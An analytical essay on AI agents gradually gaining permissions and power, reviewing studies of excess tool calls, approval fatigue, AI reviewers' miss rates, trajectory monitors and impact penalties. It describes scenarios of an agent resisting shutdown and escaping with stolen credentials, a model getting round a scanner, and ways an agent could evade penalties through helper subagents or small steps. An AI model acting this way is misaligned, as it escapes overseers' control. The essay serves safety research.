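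*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied access to private data. For example, a banking assistant asked for a balance might also fetch the transaction history and card details. Seven models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as the requests required. The model with the lowest ratio also missed the most tools it needed. Precise requests produced almost no excess calls, while vague wordings of the same requests led to 2.7 times the necessary number.

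Zhang and colleagues suggest a simple reason for the excess. Leaving out a tool the task needs may be r times as bad for the agent as calling one it doesn't need. If the chance that a tool is needed is p, the expected loss is 1 − p from calling it and r × p from leaving it out, so the agent does best by calling the tool whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 9, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed.

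They offer this as an interpretation and don't claim that models carry out the calculation. Still, it gives a plausible picture of a trained habit when applied to the data pipeline. If each of twenty permissions has a 15% chance of being needed, the agent asks for all twenty, though it needs only three on average, because failed jobs count against it and unused permissions don't.

The rates range from nearly zero to about 60% because researchers are counting different things. The low figures measure conduct that looks like a bid for power or a shortcut around an official procedure. The high figures measure choices that were somewhat broader than necessary, which are more relevant here because an overseer is likely to let them through. But they don't show an agent gradually accumulating power either. In most of these tests, the agents chose among tools they already had and then started afresh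 with the next request. No test had an agent ask a person for a little more power month after month and recorded the total.

### What organisations say about permissions piling up

Security staff complain that AI agents have too much access, but these complaints are mostly opinion. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, the chief information security officer of Immuta, says agents often hold excessive permissions, especially when they run under a user's own login. Scott gives no figures, and Immuta sells software for controlling access to data, so it benefits if companies worry about this.

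Scott thinks that privilege creep in agents is a different problem from privilege creep in people. An agent may act for several employees with different permissions, or create a second agent to do part of a job, and then nobody can tell from the log who authorised what. In his example, the log shows only that a service account opened some sensitive data. The pipeline's shared login fits that description well. Mostly, though, Scott describes agents that receive too much access at the start, which a company could discover by reading one list of permissions.

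Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) come closer to describing gradual growth in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 people who work in AI security, intelligence and related fields, and looked for ways to detect an AI system that has escaped human control. They found that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to. The account is believable and matches the pipeline manager's quiet year, but it rests on the judgements of a small number of anonymous experts.

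### Two hypothetical scenarios

Bollinger and colleagues also wrote a scenario, published in June 2026, about an agent working inside a major AI company's research systems. After a routine change to its reward function, the agent begins to favour its own survival and recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it gains more computing power by submitting requests that look legitimate. The scenario then becomes a break-in involving stolen credentials and copies of the agent running outside the company.

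None of this has happened. Bollinger and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical and say it requires abilities that current systems have not fully demonstrated. They also say there was no confirmed loss-of-control incident to test their methods on, although they wrote before OpenAI's disclosures in July. Only the first part of the scenario resembles the failure discussed here, and even that depends on an agent with a plan.

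Their other scenario doesn't require such an agent. A defence ministry gives an AI system authority over supplies, purchasing and transport, and the system pursues efficiency. Its decisions gradually depart from what commanders want, but it gives a satisfactory explanation whenever anyone asks. After six months, the ministry can't override it without disrupting its own operations. Bollinger and colleagues consider this the nearer risk because it requires only abilities that AI systems already have. The system has broad formal authority from the first day, so its power grows mostly through the ministry's increasing dependence on it, much as dependence on the agent grew when the pipeline's engineers left and refusing it became harder.

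They also describe a real project in which an agent's resource use fell rather than grew. Researchers asked the agent to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did for about $1,000. Partway through, without any prompting, it reorganised its work and cut its running costs to a tenth.

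## Can overseers keep track of what the steps add up to?

To judge how much power an agent has accumulated, an overseer needs a record of what the agent already holds, including what other people have granted it. The overseer also needs to understand what those grants allow in combination, and needs time to consider this with each new request. They may also need facts that only the agent has come across, such as what else a shared login opens. Researchers have evidence on all of these needs, but most of it concerns single dangerous actions rather than gradual accumulation.

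### What the agent already holds

Approval prompts mostly concern the action at hand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares how products request permission, notes that ChatGPT Actions and Manus by default ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the text of the command, which helps programmers but usually nobody else. A user who tires of the prompts can set up the standing approvals described earlier or, in some products, authorise a whole session at the start.

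Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule allowing an interpreter is easy to find in a settings file, but it looks like permission to use one program.

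Approval prompts have the same weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and attributed 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it approves whatever code the script contains.

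The pipeline manager did something similar when he let jobs run under the shared service account. He approved whatever that account could do, then or later. Nobody saw both that decision and the administrator's later one about the reviewer list. Even someone who had seen both might not have connected them, just as some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved unsafe requests after reading the full log.

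### Time and attention

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect overseer would approve most of them, and these rates don't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for changes. Still, the gap suggests that people look harder at a whole course of action than at a single command.

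Refusing 3% of requests would hardly slow the pipeline agent. If the manager turned down three of the agent's hundred requests, each for a 3% rise, the budget would reach about $1,759 a day instead of $1,922.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

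The reviewer blocked 800 commands that a human tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the reviewer allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

One reason for caution about the comparison is that Anthropic published it to justify making the AI reviewer the default. Another is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and people guarding their own files might do better. On the other hand, the commands were clearly dangerous and a request for another 3% is not, so people would probably find a build-up harder to notice.

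Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 147 of 201 had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Those developers had about 2.8 times the odds (plausibly 1.3 to 5.8) of approving actions without close review as the others, after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long they had used agents. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers in safety-critical settings reported less careful approval than others for six of seven types of action.

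Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue and not from growing trust. This matters if the company later treats a long run of approvals as evidence that the manager is happy with the agent. The study also found that refusals may achieve less than they seem to, because agents usually look for another route afterward. This is a problem if the person objected to the action's purpose and not just to the particular permission.

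Supervising an agent may also make people worse at supervising it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something goes wrong. In the pipeline, this happens when the engineers who understood the old jobs leave and the manager reads only summaries.

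Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage can also affect the agent's behavior. A tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed explanations. If the developer trains on those approvals, the agent learns to write more such explanations, and the next overseer has even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, though the paper presents it only as a possibility and doesn't measure it in a deployed agent.

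Their remedies include planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them, much as Anthropic's vendor did. The pipeline's company could occasionally slip in a fake request for the right to approve budgets, and give the manager a break or more training if he accepted it. Another is to review related actions together after the agent finishes a sensible unit of work. A third is to choose an overseer who doesn't benefit from the approval. That would rule out the pipeline manager, who wants the morning reports on time.

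Mitchell and colleagues argue against expecting people to adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference in the task seems to me a sound argument about attention, but it leaves open how much training or better tools would help, and their paper does not test its remedies.

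### What only the agent knows

An attentive overseer may still lack a fact that the agent has. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this with a warehouse robot and a floor operator. The robot proposes a fast grab from the top shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf bracket is sound, but the operator can't see this. The grab is worth 430 to her if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is broken. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, so she values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if she thought the chance of a broken bracket was above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%.

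The robot is also uncertain. It thinks that if the operator knew a grab was dangerous, she would be equally likely to stop it or to want the item anyway. It can act at once or ask her first, but asking reduces its payoff by 100.

Suppose the bracket is broken. If the operator treats the robot's question as routine and relies on her 30% estimate, she will say yes. Asking would then waste 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses even though the robot and the operator want the same thing.

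If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken, the operator can infer from the question that it is broken. Asking in that case gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. The bracket is broken 30% of the time, so the arrangement is worth 96 per grab. Asking is worthwhile whenever the robot thinks there is more than about a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator would stop a dangerous grab. Tong's main result is that the operator's own estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask.

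This suggests that if approval gates stop an agent at every step, its questions don't serve as warnings. Tong recommends designing the interface so that people can trust a question as a signal, for example by making questions rare.

The operator can also learn from results. In the warehouse, a broken bracket leads to a visible accident 90% of the time, so she finds out almost at once. Harm from excess access is usually less visible. Suppose that a dangerous login causes visible trouble in 2% of weeks and a safe one in 1%, and that the manager starts with the operator's 30% estimate and 34% threshold. Tong's formula then gives an average of between 45 and 220 weeks before he changes his mind. Each week without visible trouble makes him slightly more confident that the login is safe.

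The model leaves out two things that matter when power builds up. The robot and the operator share the same goal, whereas an agent that wanted more access would have a reason to keep quiet about the danger. Each round also starts afresh, so nothing the operator approves makes the robot more powerful later. Tong names extending the model to lasting effects as the main open problem.

### Reading the whole sequence

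Trajectory-level review gives the job of keeping track to a separate reviewer, usually an AI model, instead of the busy manager. The reviewer receives the user's instructions and the agent's actions so far, and judges what the actions are leading to. The amount of reading grows quickly, because a reviewer that rereads the entire record at each of 100 steps reads 5,050 steps in total, while one that checks each step alone reads 100.

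OpenAI built a monitor of this kind after its long-running model got around a scanner that checked single actions. The monitor follows the session as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. When it finds one, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if it was a false alarm. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

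OpenAI tested these safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier situations. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a detection rate. The model also might not have attempted the same action again, because its behaviour varies from run to run and OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly.

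The replay covered known problem cases, so it is weak evidence about failures nobody had seen before. It also provides no false-alarm rate for ordinary work. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, but the period was short and the group of users was limited.

The pipeline agent would probably not trigger this monitor. It never bypasses a limit, since the manager approves each increase and the administrator adds the account to the reviewer list. A reviewer would have to look for growth in what the agent holds, for instance by comparing it with a year ago. If the monitor did raise an alert, it would go to the manager, who has already given approval a hundred times.

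A record of the agent's own actions may also be incomplete. The administrator, not the agent, added the service account to the reviewer list. A reviewer that read all of the agent's actions would miss this unless it could also see changes to the account's permissions.

### An AI reviewer with published error rates

Anthropic's AI reviewer for Claude Code judges one action at a time, but it also sees the user's messages and the agent's commands from earlier in the session. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool output so that a malicious web page can't give the reviewer instructions. Adding both back made the reviewer worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and tool output made it miss fewer such actions, but it then blocked things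 people had plainly asked for.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action at more length and may let it through. Anthropic tested both stages on real commands from its employees, on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | Harmless commands blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented data leaks missed |
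|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more real oversteps through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for oversteps could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

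This is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes that a full history will expose a build-up. The pipeline's history shows that the budget has grown nineteenfold, but it also shows that the manager has approved every increase so far. A reviewer looking for consent would find a hundred approvals.

The reviewer can catch a sudden jump in access. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says the reviewer blocked this because the role was far broader than the request. No step in the pipeline has such a mismatch between the request and the access.

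Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the AI reviewer. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. None of its published tests measures whether the reviewer notices a gradual gain in access.

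### The cost of false alarms

Even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise too many alarms. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent. A session of 100 harmless steps then has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of passing without an alarm, so the reviewer interrupts about 63% of such sessions. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured, it would interrupt about 33% of harmless 100-step sessions and about 98% of harmless 1,000-step sessions.

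In practice, errors probably cluster, so they would affect fewer sessions. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, according to Anthropic, though some of those blocks must have been correct. A block also doesn't always interrupt anyone. Claude first looks for a safer way to proceed, and the product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. People are interrupted less often, but the agent also gets several attempts to find a version of the action that passes.

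Judging each session once, as a whole, avoids this accumulation of errors, but when harmful sessions are rare, most of the alarms can be false. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and that the reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 8 harmful sessions and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its alarms are real. A user who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right about 93% of the time, and this kind of experience teaches people to click through. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

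The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. If 500 of the 10,000 sessions were harmful, the same reviewer would flag 400 of them and 95 harmless ones, so 81% of its alarms would be real. Deliberate plots to gain power are presumably rare, so alarms about them would mostly be false. Leftover permissions may be common, in which case a reviewer that looked for excess access would waste much less of people's time. It also wouldn't have to guess at the agent's motives.

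### A reviewer with no stake in the outcome

An AI reviewer might have aims of its own and let an agent gather power because doing so served those aims. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a model, the Predictor, that they argue is unlikely to have aims. Its developers would train it to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data, and would never reward it for what happens after someone uses its estimates.

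Before releasing each output, a filter called the Guardrail would use the Predictor to estimate how much the output would raise the chance of some specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the rise reached a limit, α, the Guardrail would withhold the output. The paper measures the rise in log-odds, where adding 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. One harm it discusses is the system concentrating money, computing power or political influence in a single actor, possibly itself, beyond a set threshold.

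A Predictor counts as dangerous if everything its Guardrail lets through, taken together, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a second limit, A. The theorem says that

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every group and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends mainly on whether C and R are really small.

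The argument for a small R is that a large harm requires many mistakes in the same direction. To let a system gather resources, a Predictor would have to underrate the danger of a long series of outputs while staying accurate enough elsewhere to do well in training. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that gradually harms 100 users through 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would misjudge any given message, and the errors were independent, the share that misjudged all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

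They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the number is only illustrative. But independence is what makes the number so small. Ngo made the same point against Turner, arguing that one mistaken belief can produce a long run of mistaken approvals. A Predictor that wrongly thought shared logins were harmless would misjudge every request for one, with no coordination beyond that belief. R might still be small, but the paper argues this informally and acknowledges that nobody can compute R or C in practice.

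The argument that C is small depends on no training signal reflecting the consequences of using the Predictor, so that training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors. Developers would break this condition if they picked the version that led to the best results after release. The theorem also simply assumes that training doesn't concentrate on dangerous Predictors by accident.

The paper's definition of "dangerous" is also limited because it relies on the estimates of an ideal Predictor, one that draws the best conclusions from the available data. If the data contain nothing about how a service account could end up approving its own requests, even the ideal Predictor may underrate that risk, and the result would count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues say that whether the data are good enough is a separate question.

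They admit an exception for the case that matters most here. Even the ideal Predictor judges outputs one at a time, so many acceptable outputs could add up to a large effect. They therefore have to assume that the total effect stays below A, or check it for each use. Suppose that α is 0.01, that every approved step raises the log-odds of harm by 0.009, and that these increases add up. Even if every estimate is correct, a harm that starts with a 1% chance has a chance of about 2.4% after 100 steps and about 99% after 1,000.

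For a task of fixed length, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests dividing the total limit among the steps. With A at 0.1 and 100 steps, each step could add at most 0.001, and the Guardrail would refuse all the steps in this example. The pipeline has no fixed length, so the limit can't be divided this way. The company could reset the allowance every month, but at 0.1 a month the log-odds could rise by 6 in five years, enough to raise a 1% chance to about 80%. Or it could keep a running total and stop when the allowance ran out, and someone would then have to decide whether to grant more. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among such schemes to future work.

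## Can the agent itself be made to avoid small gains in power?

An agent that avoided power it didn't need would leave its overseer much less to track. Some researchers have tried to build this restraint into the agent's objective, mostly by subtracting a penalty whenever an action changes what the agent could do. The agent calculates the penalty from everything it already holds, so the manager doesn't have to remember sixty earlier requests. But the method needs a definition of power that a program can calculate.

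### Power as average success

Alex Turner and Rohin Shah, who both argued with Ngo about myopic training, helped to write one. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do, on average, if its goal were drawn at random from a wide range:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from situation s onwards under goal R, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current situation, which it can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total over time into an average per step.

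Suppose every goal assigns each situation a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently switched off stays in one situation, so its average reward, and therefore its power, is 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two situations and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random draws. With k situations to choose from, its power is k/(k + 1). Nine options give 0.9, ten give about 0.909, and the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. On this measure, the more options an agent already has, the less power it gains from another.

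An action is more power-seeking than an alternative if, on average, it leads to situations where the agent has more power. Asking for a 3% rise is therefore more power-seeking than not asking, however good the reason.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if an agent can move between two situations in a single step, in either direction, its power in the two differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, one such step changes power by at most 0.01. This limit would still allow a hundred such steps to raise an agent's power across the full range, from 0 to 1.

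The measure of power depends heavily on the choice of goals. If the only possible goal were to be switched off, a switched-off agent would have the most power. The paper's main theorem, that most goals make it optimal to seek power, applies to agents that act optimally in environments with certain symmetries, and trained agents may behave differently. Nobody could calculate the formula for a real data pipeline, because that would require knowing the best possible behaviour under every goal. The penalties that follow use a limited set of stand-in goals instead.

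### Charging the agent for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stood on the shortest path. They subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

reward for the task − β × (difference between the present situation and the baseline)

The weight β lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty. A robot should walk around a vase rather than break it, but it has to break eggs to make an omelette, and a flat ban on irreversible actions would prevent that.

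Their measure of difference is relative reachability:

difference = (1/N) × sum over all N situations x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(now, x), 0)

The term reach(y, x) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the sooner the agent could get from y to x. Breaking a hundred vases puts more situations out of reach than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. But the "max" in the formula means that only losses count. A bigger budget lets the agent reach more, so the pipeline agent would receive no penalty for any of its hundred budget increases. Krakovna and colleagues were concerned with damage, not power, and they point out that the penalty could count gains as well as losses.

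Attainable utility preservation does count both. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, the designer picks a set of extra goals that the agent is never asked to pursue. Q(s,a) stands for the most reward the agent could get under one of them if it took action a in situation s and then did its best:

penalty(s,a) = sum over the extra goals of |Q(s,a) − Q(s, do nothing)|

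agent's reward = R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) / scale(s)

The scale is the agent's total ability to pursue the extra goals if it does nothing, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody minds if the agent gets better at the right goal. This is because an agent about to be shut down can increase its ability to pursue almost every goal by hiding, and a penalty that counted only losses would not penalize hiding.

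The experiments tested this on small grids. In one, the agent was switched off after two moves unless it disabled the switch, which it was meant to leave alone. The agent using the full method left it alone. Agents using relative reachability, or a version of attainable utility preservation that counted only losses, disabled it. The extra goals were 30 randomly generated reward functions unrelated to the task, and five were enough. A follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) needed only one random goal to avoid many side effects in much larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live and die by simple rules.

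λ has to be chosen carefully. In the small grids, reaching the goal ended the game, so the agent could do nothing else afterward and received the maximum penalty. With λ above 1, the agent never finished the task.

### The hundredth rise under three baselines

The agent's penalty depends heavily on the baseline. For the data pipeline, suppose that the agent's ability to pursue each extra goal is proportional to its daily budget, so that penalties can be expressed in dollars a day before scaling. Suppose also that the company would have raised the budget from $100 to $300 on its own when it opened new sales regions. The hundredth request raises the budget from $1,866 to $1,922.

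| Baseline | Budget used for comparison | Charge at the hundredth rise |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | $100 | $1,822 |
| The world had the agent never acted | $300 | $1,622 |
| Doing nothing from now on | $1,866 | $56 |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to know, but it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. If the company tripled the budget unasked, the agent would face a $200 penalty and would have a reason to resist the increase. Krakovna and colleagues show the same incentive in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. An agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten the sushi.

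Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but creates another. In a second conveyor-belt test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. It collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. This behavior is perverse for vases but close to what a company wants for leftover permissions, because the agent lowers its penalty by handing back what it has finished with. However, it has the same reason to hand back a budget that the morning reports still need. The comparison also requires an estimate of what would have happened over many months without the agent, and the $300 here is an assumption.

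With the third baseline, stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for each change and not at all for leaving things alone. In the tests of Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, this was the only version that passed all five grids. However, it handles delayed effects poorly. Suppose an extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the off switch now is then worth 250, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it is worth 249, so the agent's penalty for escaping shutdown is only 1. The remedy is to follow both branches further ahead. The agent compares disabling the switch and then waiting with only waiting. The second branch now ends in shutdown, so the penalty is larger.

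This baseline is poorly suited to gradual accumulation because the agent incurs no penalty for keeping a permission it has long had no use for, or for power that other people give it. The administrator would have put the shared account on the reviewer list whether or not the agent acted at that moment, so the penalty for the most dangerous gain in the story is zero.

### Adding the charges up

A charge of $56 for one step covers only part of the increase, but the hundred charges again form a telescoping sum. They add up to $1,822, exactly the difference between the last budget and the first. A single request for the whole $1,822 would cost the agent the same, so it saves nothing by splitting the request into a hundred pieces.

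A threshold on each step doesn't account for the total increase. If the designers allow any step that raises the budget by less than $60, all hundred rises pass. The rule first refuses the 103rd, when the budget has already reached $2,039.

Summing discourages gains in power but does not cap them, because the agent still takes every increase that earns it more than the penalty. The absolute value in the formula also penalizes reductions. An agent that gives back $56 a day incurs another $56 penalty, so it has a reason to keep power it no longer needs. Penalizing only increases would fix this, and researchers have considered that variant.

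The scaling is a more serious problem. The penalty for each rise is divided by what the agent could already do, so the hundredth 3% rise adds a penalty of 0.03 × λ, the same as the first. A hundred rises add up to 3λ, while a single request for the same final budget would be penalized by 1,822/100 × λ, or about 18.2λ. The gradual route therefore receives about a sixth of the penalty, because of the same moving baseline that defeated the manager's 5% rule. *Conservative Agency* also allows the designer to scale by the effect of a fixed mild action instead. The small penalties would then add up to the penalty for the single request, as long as that effect stayed the same size while the agent gained power.

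Early hopes for these methods were high. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early paper on the idea, described it as what appeared to be a major step towards neutralising the drive to acquire resources. It also suggested that, with a safe measure, badly aimed agents would do small bad things instead of big ones. For an agent that runs indefinitely, that is reassuring only if someone limits how many of these small things it does.

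### Passing the power to a helper

An agent may also avoid the penalty by having something else hold the power. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that wants to press a blue button and whose penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. It builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever the first robot wants. Building the helper doesn't change how fast the first robot could reach the red button, so the penalty is zero. Under stepwise inaction, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, so the first robot then stands still forever while the helper acts for it.

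Looking further ahead doesn't necessarily help. The agent can program its helper to protect the agent's measured ability as long as the agent behaves as the calculation assumes, and to act without that restriction otherwise. This fails if the calculation assumes that the agent does nothing, because the agent really is doing nothing and the helper can't distinguish the assumed behavior from the actual behavior. But the comparison then behaves much like the baseline in which the agent never acted.

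That baseline works better, though the helper still gains some freedom. The first robot has to take a long corridor to the blue button because the short one passes too close to the red button. The helper can take the short one because the penalty depends only on what the first robot could do. Armstrong describes this as a slide from "don't become able to do it" to "don't do it". The pipeline agent could set up a second program with its own budget, and the agent's own spending power would not change as long as it couldn't give the second program orders. If it could, the second program's budget would count as the agent's own, so the agent has to give up some control to avoid the penalty.

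The seemingly obvious fix of adding the helper's abilities to the agent's requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong gives the example of a boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and a helper with fixed programming is more like the boulder than one might think. He attributes the whole difficulty to the penalty depending on the agent's possible future actions, so the agent can lower it by restricting those actions in advance.

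Krakovna replied that the choice of baseline mattered as well as the choice of measure, and Armstrong agreed. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that, under stepwise inaction, a helper lets the agent avoid every such penalty. Under the baseline in which the agent never acted, a helper makes no difference if the measure describes the world rather than the particular agent. For the pipeline, that would mean measuring what all the company's programs can spend together. However, this baseline gives the agent an incentive to put the vase back on the belt.

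Another reply is to drop the extra goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. An agent gains power in order to pursue that goal, so it can hardly gain anything useful without raising this measure. This rules out arrangements in which a helper holds some irrelevant ability steady while the agent gains power in every way it cares about. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the penalty is still zero whenever the agent does nothing, and the agent may be able to time the helper's construction so that each step appears to improve its ability no more than pausing would.

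Agents built on language models already create other agents to do parts of a job, so the helper is plausible. But deliberately exploiting the penalty formula would require an agent with its own aim and a good understanding of the formula. An agent that had merely drifted into holding too much power would have no reason to look for a way around the penalty.

### Rewarding human power instead

In 2025, two researchers proposed turning the idea around. Under the scheme of Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the AI system has no task reward at all, and tries to increase what people are able to achieve. For each person h,

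W(h) = log₂ of X(h), where X(h) = sum over possible goals g of V(h,g)^ζ

V(h,g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they wanted it, given their mistakes, other people's habits and how the system behaves. A person who can reliably choose between two outcomes has X = 2, which is one bit of power. The exponent ζ is set above 1 to favour reliability. With ζ = 2, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, which have four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with probability 1/2, so X = 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits.

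The system then combines the measures of each person's power so as to protect those with the least. In the simplest setting, it tries to keep the sum of 1/X(h) low. If two people have two reliable options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses an option and the other gains a million, the sum rises slightly above 1, so the system prefers to leave things as they were. The system never guesses what anyone wants, and it avoids maximizing the measure in case the measure has missed something.

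Heitzig and Potham tested it in one small grid, where a locked door separated a person from the square they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted. The result shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour, but the robot in this test could not have gained anything for itself.

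Otherwise, the paper relies on analysing simple situations. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a system might gain even more power than the people it helps, for instance if its research produces findings that only it can understand. It might give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs led them to cooperate badly. It would generally disable a button that destroys it, unless it thought people were very unlikely to press it, and it might also disable its pause button if it considered itself very useful. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that all of these behaviours are undesirable, since the system would adopt them only when they increased human power as a whole.

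That defence gives little protection in the data pipeline. A larger budget gets the reports out and gives the manager more options, so the agent would have reason to ask for every 3% increase. It would not be penalised for its own growth unless that growth reduced what people could do. The measure also counts what the manager can achieve with the agent's help, so it doesn't reflect the loss when the engineers who understood the old jobs leave. To counter this kind of dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even working against human power. The pipeline agent would then have a reason to make sure somebody else can still run the jobs.

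### Putting the restraint into words

None of these formulas is easy to apply to a language model, but a language model can learn from written descriptions. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a model whose only goal is to keep a chosen person or group, its principal, able to understand, correct and control it. The model would acquire resources only as its principal directed and for the principal's benefit. The proposal builds on a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues and on Harms's own earlier framework. The paper is a research agenda, and it includes testing whether this corrigibility survives as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

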